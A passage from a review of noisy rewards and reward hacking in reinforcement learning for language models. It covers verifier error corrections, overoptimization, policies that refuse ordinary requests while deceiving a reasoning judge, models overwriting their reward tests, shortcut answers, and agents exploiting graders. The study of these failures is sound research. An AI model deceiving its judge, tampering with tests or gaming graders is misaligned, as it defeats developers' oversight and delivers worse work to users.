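corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

The checker from the start of this section accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so the formula gives an accepted answer a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction increases the variance of the rewards, severely when J is small, because the formula divides by J. GRPO would also undo the correction when it rescales the rewards, so researchers apply the correction after that step.

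Another method needs only the false-negative rate. Suppose that rate is 20%, and training gives accepted answers a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers a weight of −0.8. A right answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer has an average weight of −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. This weight is negative as long as the false-positive rate is below 80%, so on average training pushes only against wrong answers. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule rejects.

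Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised scores by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code.

Both methods assume that every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. That assumption fails when a reference answer matches the model's mistake. Zhu and Kang gave the method based on false negatives the true noise rates, but it still didn't consistently improve results in maths or on the database questions. Four other variants of GRPO, designed to make training more stable, didn't help in maths either. With half of the labels wrong, all five methods ended 3.1 to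 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels.

A second checker can reduce the errors instead of adjusting for them. Xu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that a rule had rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. Rechecking rejected answers can only lower the false-negative rate and raise the false-positive rate, so it helps if the new model recovers more right answers than it lets wrong ones through. If the weaker Math-Verify set-up and the trained checking model in Tao and colleagues' audit made independent errors, together they would accept 69% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.61, compared with 0.37 and 0.43 alone. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an answer that is hard for one checker is often hard for another. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading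 models, acting as judges, made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

Similar adjustments exist for comparisons. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which in effect allows for 5% reversed labels. Suppose the reward model scores B ahead of A by 10, but a rater chose A. The usual loss is about 10, and training shifts the scores strongly towards the rater's choice. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and hardly changes with the gap, so a single odd label has almost no effect on the scores. Another option, which also works for DPO, is to treat every label as 90% the recorded choice and 10% its opposite. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, instead of infinite.

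These adjustments also assume that reversals are random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested preference training on labels whose errors depended on features of the items compared. A leading noise-robust method got significantly worse in some settings, and a method not designed to handle label errors often did better.

In Gupta and Joshi's review, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for systematically wrong reference answers. For the database questions, one researcher proposed each correction and another verified it, repeating this until they agreed. That is practical for 600 questions, but much harder for the tens of thousands that a large training run uses.

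## Reward hacking under learned preferences and under checkers

Rechecking labels before training can't catch an error that is rare at first. Suppose a checker never rejects a right answer but accepts any wrong one that contains a certain phrase, and the policy writes that phrase in one in a thousand wrong answers. In an audit, the checker would have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a J of 0.999. Training then makes the phrase more common, because it always earns a reward. If the odds of the phrase double every 50 steps, it appears in half of the policy's wrong answers after 500 steps and in 99.9% of them after 1,000. J is then about 0.001, although the checker has not changed.

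Random errors can't grow like this because the policy has no way to repeat them. A wrong program that happens to pass the tests for one task is also hard to exploit, since writing it again earns no reward on any other task. An error is exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger repeatedly, preferably on every question.

### Which errors take over

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to an otherwise perfect checker and trained two small open models on sums of long decimal numbers. In one set of runs, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker. It stalled at 64.3% when the word was a polite opening and fell to 0.6% when it was a word associated with programming.

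The policies adopted the whole style of answer that went with the word, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. The polite answers still contained sound arithmetic. In the other case, the policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the answers containing it. In a group of eight answers with two correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the trigger appears in one correct answer and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3 = +0.19. If it appears only in wrong answers, the figure is −0.58. They repeated the experiment with many short phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training, and found a rough pattern:

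| How common the trigger is at first | Answers with it are better than average | Answers with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| More common | Accuracy rises, then stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rarer | The trigger often spreads anyway, and accuracy stalls | The trigger fades and does little harm |

The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much it would harm training. In another test, the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left the policy with little to learn from, and accuracy stalled. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

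Checker faults that reject right answers did less harm, because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and the other model learned to confuse the language detector, and both then got better at the sums.

### True scores that rise and fall

Learned rewards also contain exploitable errors, and researchers measured their effect well before verifier-based RL became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its labels, then trained policies against those proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

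A simple formula, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates, fits the gold score well:

gain in true score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d = e^(a/b − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times as large, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for reward models of every size, while b changed smoothly with size, so they could predict the height of the peak from the size of the reward model.

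Reward hacking also occurs without a reward model. The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the true score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in that score and may have made it worse.

DeepSeek saw the same pattern in practice when it trained on its reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to biases or mistakes in the reward model that the policy can learn to exploit. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

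That seems to have been enough to get most of what DeepSeek wanted. During the last stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. A language model judges AlpacaEval, so the results could reflect some of the same biases. But DeepSeek-R1 also tied for first in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on human votes.

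DeepSeek could see the problem because programming contests are scored independently of anyone's preferences. If DeepSeek had rewarded only poems, it would have had no such score, and the rising reward would have looked like progress.

### Policies that fool the reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, updated Gao's design for language models that act as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The researchers used these to train smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Some judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first. These learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on its scores.

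Three open models then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge periodically scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

Every policy trained on a direct-scoring judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the largest.

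Policies trained on the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved in the gold judge's scores, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But the best of these policies, which started as Llama-3.1-8B, earned its high scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding the refusal with text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. All of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

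The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and behind only o3 (92.4%) among the models listed. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it won 39.1%. Another policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. This policy had learned a similar kind of deception, so comparing answers did not prevent the problem, and training took about six times as long.

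Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict any of this. The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold judge on existing answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and how the gold judge rated the policies trained using those judges.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's final rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct scores | 87.8 | Low |
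| 14B, direct scores, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | High, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |

A likely explanation is that imitation gave the small judges some of the gold judge's blind spots along with its way of reasoning, so anything that fooled a small judge had a good chance of fooling the gold judge. Judges that reasoned at greater length also led to higher gold scores, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard-V2, so not every policy learns a trick that carries over so widely.

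In Gao's experiments, and with the direct-scoring judges here, hacking appeared as a gap between the training score and a better judge's score. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, so only reading the answers revealed the deception. The gold judge still missed the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn about this kind of output.

If the requests had been maths problems, comparing the policy's answers with the reference answers would have shown that it had stopped solving them. Open-ended requests have no reference answers. In this case a person could easily see the fault because the policy refused to write at all, and human raters would presumably have marked it down. A goldfish poem tuned to a judge's peculiar taste would be harder to catch, because readers could say they didn't like it but not that the judge was wrong. So after a policy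 has trained for a long time on one judge, a high win rate from a similar judge is weak evidence of good writing, even when the two judges come from different companies.

### Can a policy game a rule?

Flattery has no effect on a compiler, but a policy can still earn reward for bad output, without tricking the program, if the program tests the wrong thing. Developers often choose rule-based checks partly because they expect them to resist hacking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls such checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and Gupta and Joshi cite a survey that presents verifier-based RL as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that nobody can trick a compiler or a proof checker.

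*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a checker that can be gamed. The model sees descriptions of several trains and the direction each one travels, and has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker runs the proposed rule on those same trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. A list of the individual trains and their directions also passes, although it contains no general rule.

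Helff and colleagues closed this loophole by renaming the trains and cars and rerunning the same answer. A real rule still works, because red cars are still red, but a list of the old names fails. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the stricter one. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

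Some released models take the same shortcut. GPT-5-nano produced a list or a disguised list on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and found a real rule on only 3%. The larger GPT-5 took a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 puzzles. Giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason increased its shortcuts from none to more than 80. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 took none. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, so these comparisons can't show that verifier-based RL caused the shortcuts, but the training experiment shows that it can cause them.

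A checker can do even less to prevent hacking if the policy can alter it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the tests that determined their reward. Two of eight models learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. In a second version, six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of these models began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed. In a separate study, one small model failed in its early attempts to tamper and stopped trying for a while, but later tampered in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Models returned to tampering most readily when they rarely earned rewards honestly, as happens on hard problems.

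Some language models used as checkers are also easy to exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted as correct. In another, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers.

### Leaks that nobody exploits

Faulty tests don't always lead to hacking. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and another project added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or only the extra tests as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each version.

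Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests inflated the reward during training. On tasks held out from training, the model trained on extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and based on the analysis, a true gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. Zhang set the main predictions and the 1.5-point margin in advance, so the result didn't come from searching for a convenient measure. Two other small models gave similar results.

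Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 48% of the programs were clearly wrong. In the rest, the extra tests were often at fault. The models had made the same mistakes before any training, and the wrong programs' share of the rewards hardly changed during training (14.5% early on and 15.2% at the end). On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single trick.

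This is partly because a right program and a wrong one earn the same reward when both pass, so training does not push towards the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the reward did push towards mistakes, but each mistake worked on only one task. These experiments could not rule out that larger models and longer training would lead to a more general exploit.

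*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts in the literature. In one, verifier-based RL tolerates false positives, and any hacking comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies hacking. Zhang's results support the first account and Helff's support the second. The results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether a single habit earns rewards across many questions. Listing the trains does, but exploiting a bug in one small program does not.

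The claim that a policy cannot game checkable rewards therefore holds only in favourable conditions. A policy has little to exploit when it must give a numerical answer, the reference answer is sound, and it has no access to the checker. It can still guess, or reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The risk grows when the tests cover only part of the goal, as most software tests do. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the software bugs sampled from a standard benchmark.

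### How often agents cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often finished models cheat when they work as agents. The models use tools to complete six-step tasks, in which they take in data, check and transform it, and produce results that a script grades. Gupta and Joshi report that the 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

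That range doesn't show which kind of reward causes the hacking, since developers train on both and the companies' methods differ in many other ways. The benchmark's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero is better controlled, because the two models share an architecture and pretraining. The paper treats it as strong evidence of a link between heavy reinforcement learning and reward hacking, but the models' entire post-training differs, not only the use of reinforcement learning.

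### How hacking comes to light, and how soon

A developer can't find hacking by watching the reward, because the reward goes up whether or not the model is hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run doesn't help detect the errors that a checker accepts, since right answers and accepted mistakes are both recorded as a 1. The developer needs information from outside the training loop, such as a stricter check of some answers.

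For checkable tasks, an outside check is often easy to run. Helff and colleagues only had to rename some trains, and Zhang could run a hundred more tests. For open-ended tasks, the outside check is another judge or a person. Another judge may share the first one's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did, and people can approve persuasive mistakes.

Neither kind of reward is reliably slower to hack, as these cases show:

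| Reward | When hacking appeared | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic checker that accepts near misses | By about step 50 | Egashira and colleagues |
| Tests the policy can overwrite, after imitating examples with tampering | Within 100 steps, in two of six models | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model checking maths answers | Within about 170 steps, in most of the runs that collapsed | Gupta and Joshi |
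| Rule checker for train puzzles | About step 250 | Helff and colleagues |
| Another language model checking maths answers | About step 450 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Reasoning judge for general requests | After about 700 to 1,000 steps | Liu and colleagues |
| Leaky tests for short programs | Not within 800 steps | Zhang |

The steps aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and different numbers of answers per step. Researchers also planted some of these faults to study them, so the table can't show how common hacking is in ordinary training. It does show that a short trial run without problems proves little, particularly with a judge that reasons.

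### What slows or stops it

The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. It restrains right answers and tricks alike, because the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then normalizes, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a trick receives a reward of 1 and all other answers receive 0. If β is 0.1, the trick goes from 0.1% of answers to about 96%. Raising β to 1 keeps it at about 0.3%, but a right answer with the same reward then rises only from 10% to 23%. Liu and colleagues added a drift penalty to training with direct-scoring judges, and it did not prevent hacking.

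Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. DeepSeek could judge this from its Codeforces results. In Gao's formula, the best stopping point depends on a and b, which a developer can estimate only with some measure of the true score. For poems, getting that measure means asking readers to judge the model's output repeatedly during training.

Another option is to make the reward harder to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists two approaches that have reduced reward hacking with learned rewards. One combines several reward models, so that a trick has to work on all of them, and the other lowers an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes.

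Developers can also train a judge on the tricks that have already fooled it. In the experiment with empty answers, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search still found tricks that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

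Checkers are easier to repair, because a developer can often identify the exact loophole and close it. Tightening the graders for agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Developers can do some of this work before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or sending it many automatically generated answers to see which it wrongly accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and could predict fairly well which tests would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false positives. Searching before training is less likely to find tricks that the policy invents only after hundreds of steps.

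Egashira and colleagues tested replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. When they did this on every tenth step, the policies that would otherwise have stalled mostly recovered, but preventing a collapse required doing it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work, so the faulty checker kept accepting everything and the policies learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

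For open-ended tasks, people would have to replace the perfect checker. Each run in that experiment lasted 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. Checking every tenth step would mean reading 12,800 answers, which a well-funded project could manage, and checking every second step would mean reading 64,000. The readers would also have to notice what the judge had missed, which is easy when a policy refuses to write a poem and much harder when it invents a convincing statistic.

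## Checkers and rubrics applied to questions with no right answer

Reading tens of thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers have looked for features of open-ended answers that a program or a judge can check instead. No program can tell whether a poem about a goldfish is good, but a program can count its lines, and a judge can confirm that it mentions a goldfish. Training then improves whatever the check measures. The poems get better only as long as better poems get higher marks, and training can lead to poems that get high marks without being good.

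### A letter that passes every test

Suppose a developer wants a policy to write better condolence letters. Ruth's husband David has died, and a friend of hers asks for help with a letter. The policy writes two drafts:

> Dear Ruth, I am sorry for your loss. David once lent me a ladder, which was in good condition. If you require help, please let me know. Yours sincerely.

> Dear Ruth, I keep hearing David laugh at his own jokes before he gets to the end. I'll leave supper on your step on Thursday. You don't need to answer the door or this letter.

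A judge marks both on five criteria, worth one point each.

| Criterion | Ladder letter | Supper letter |
|---|---|---|
| Names the person who died | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the writer is sorry | Yes | No |
| Includes a memory of him | Yes | Yes |
| Offers help | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 100 words | Yes | Yes |

The ladder letter scores 5 and the supper letter 4. If these two drafts were the whole group, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, and training would make letters like the first more likely. The judge applied the rubric correctly, and every criterion is sensible. Among letters that people write, those that meet all five may well be better on average. But a policy in training isn't limited to the letters people write, and the ladder letter is an easy way to score 5.

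The developer could add a sixth criterion, "the letter is warm", but two judges might disagree about it and no program could test it. Scoring it would require the kind of judgement that the list was supposed to replace.

### Instructions that a program can check

Some requests have a part that can be checked. If Ruth's friend asks for fewer than 100 words, a letter of 140 words breaks the instruction, however good it is. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 29 new constraints of this kind, each with a short program to test it, and added them to 25 existing ones. They attached these constraints to ordinary requests and trained several models with GRPO, rewarding an answer only for meeting its constraints. One was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, taken after its DPO stage.

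| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (constraints seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests, marked by a judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The model got much better at following constraints, including ones it had not been trained on. Its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, though the paper describes the harm to other abilities as slight.

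An example from the paper suggests why. A user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Nobody can write a very usable recipe that way, so the model has to favour either the recipe or the constraint. Many models favour the recipe, but those trained on constraints tend to favour the constraint. Their reward checked only the constraint, so a string of unrelated words would earn full marks if none repeated. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model's score to balance the checks.

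Code also can't test every constraint that users set. *VerIF* (2025) used programs to check constraints such as length and a language model to judge those about content and style. The model trained with both scored 72.0% on CFBench, a test of following constraints, compared with 59.0% when trained with only the programs and 73.0% with only the judge.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Another substitute is similarity to an existing good answer. The simplest version uses BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried BLEU as a reward for open-ended requests. A small Qwen model trained with this reward averaged 23.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 26.7 for one trained to imitate the same number of reference answers.

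They then designed a more selective reward. A language model reads each reference answer, lists the key points that any answer should cover, and picks out a few keywords for each. Together the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. For each key point, a program lists the keywords in the order they appear in the reference and in the policy's answer, and computes

score = length of the longest sequence that both lists contain in the same order / length of the longer list

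Suppose the keywords for one point in the condolence letter are "David", "laugh" and "jokes". A draft that uses each once, in that order, scores 3/3 = 1, while one that runs through the three words four times scores 3/12 = 0.25. Plain keyword counting would give both full marks. When Jiang and colleagues switched to plain counting, the policy wrote extremely long answers that fit in more keywords, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, no better than when they removed the keywords from the reward (18.1).

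The other half of the reward covers style. The language model writes small programs that test whether an answer resembles the reference in length, headings and other measurable features, and it gives each program a weight.

With both halves, the policy averaged 31.1. Training on the scores of a Skywork reward model gave 28.8, and training on a checklist marked by GPT-4o-mini gave 28.3. Imitating ten times as many reference answers gave 30.5, nearly as high, and did slightly better on AlpacaEval (25.1 against 23.7). Compared with assigning random rewards, the method slowed each training step by less than 1%, while the reward model slowed it by 8%.

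This reward should work best when good answers share much of their content, as good explanations of photosynthesis do. Good condolence letters share less, so an excellent one about David's garden could contain none of the keywords about his laugh. Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by using three references for each request and taking the best match for each key point, but three letters can't cover everything Ruth's friends might remember. Keywords also can't establish that a statement is true, since "David never laughed at jokes" contains all three keywords.

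### How a rubric becomes a reward

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can apply one at a time. An answer doesn't have to resemble any particular text to meet them. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, while language models wrote those for many training sets.

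During training, a judge receives the prompt, the policy's answer and the rubric, and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Criteria can describe faults as well as merits, and each has a weight:

reward = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric gives 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for advising them to talk to a pharmacist, 2 for suggesting another painkiller, and 5 for not stating a wrong dose. An accurate answer that leaves out the other painkiller scores (5 + 3 + 5)/15 = 0.87. One that includes everything but gets a dose wrong scores (5 + 3 + 2)/15 = 0.67. If the rubric's writer had not thought to check for a wrong dose, the first answer would score 8/10 = 0.8 and the dangerous one would get full marks.

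The way a rubric is written also affects how well training works. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a language model wrote a rubric for each writing task. Imitation training with these rubrics did very slightly worse than training without any when the model wrote each rubric in one step, but better when it first found possible criteria and then consolidated them in a separate step.

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the results of ordinary rubric-based training in medicine and science. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large public collection, and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

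| Test | 4B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (rubrics) | 37.4 → 52.0 | 43.9 → 57.9 |
| ResearchQA (rubrics) | 64.3 → 74.5 | 68.3 → 77.3 |
| MedQA (known answers) | 64.8 → 68.4 | 73.5 → 78.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (known answers) | 42.3 → 47.7 | 52.6 → 56.0 |

The last two rows are the most convincing because MedQA's medical exam questions and GPQA's graduate-level science questions have right answers, so a policy can't raise its score by pleasing a judge. Training the two models to imitate good answers from the same collection lowered their GPQA scores by 5 and 13 points. The gains on the two tests marked with rubrics are two to four times as large as on the tests with known answers. The scales aren't comparable, but some of the difference may come from learning what tends to earn points under a rubric.

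### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the criteria leave out something that matters, as they did with the ladder letter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately.

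Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked some of the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

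Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

So by the end of medical training with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false credit. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

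GPT-5.4 then sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made, and in 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Writing criteria that each ask for only one thing might prevent some of the first kind, but the researchers did not test this.

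They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. At intervals, they had the policy write answers while it was shown the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The score from GPT-4o-mini was still rising near the end of training, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

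Some of the remaining errors under GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's mistakes. When medical and science experts marked a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B and each panel member scored about 80 out of 100 for matching the experts' verdicts.

### When the criteria leave out what matters

With the stronger judge, the policy mostly met the criteria it got credit for. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether its answers had improved by having the panel compare the trained medical model with the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

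The judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7 when they worked without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a suggestion to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults made up only 8.6%. Over training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, but the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose fastest, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer nearly tripled in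 length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers made more claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more of the content criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly by saying more. These are correlations, and nobody has yet retrained the model with more weight on faults to see whether the problem goes away.

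The 78.4% also depends on what the judges looked for. They had no question-specific rubrics, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A patient who wanted every possibility covered might choose differently, and no patients or doctors compared the two models. On HealthBench's questions, the same judges' overall rating was only slightly lower for the trained model, falling from 4.64 to 4.41.

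Overall quality also depended on the judge used in training. In medicine, GPT-5.4's scores for overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

Hou and colleagues used the same judge and rubrics, and their models got better at exam questions. The two results are compatible because an exam question allows only one answer, so a model that has learned more medicine will score higher. In free text, the same model can obscure what it knows with disclaimers and doubtful extra claims.

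### The same letter for everyone

A judge who marks one letter at a time can't see that the policy sends the same letter to everyone. Neither preference training nor checking prevents this. Preference training can turn a 60/40 split between readers into nearly uniform output, and *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reviews direct evidence that it narrows what models write. Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after imitation alone, and Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Another group attributes the narrowing to raters' consistent preference for familiar text. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) adds that different models converge on similar outputs, and that essays people write with an aligned model are less varied than those they write with a base model.

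Checkers can have the same effect even when style doesn't affect the score. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), researchers built a model that wrote database queries in five styles. After GRPO training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the model wrote most of its answers in one style.

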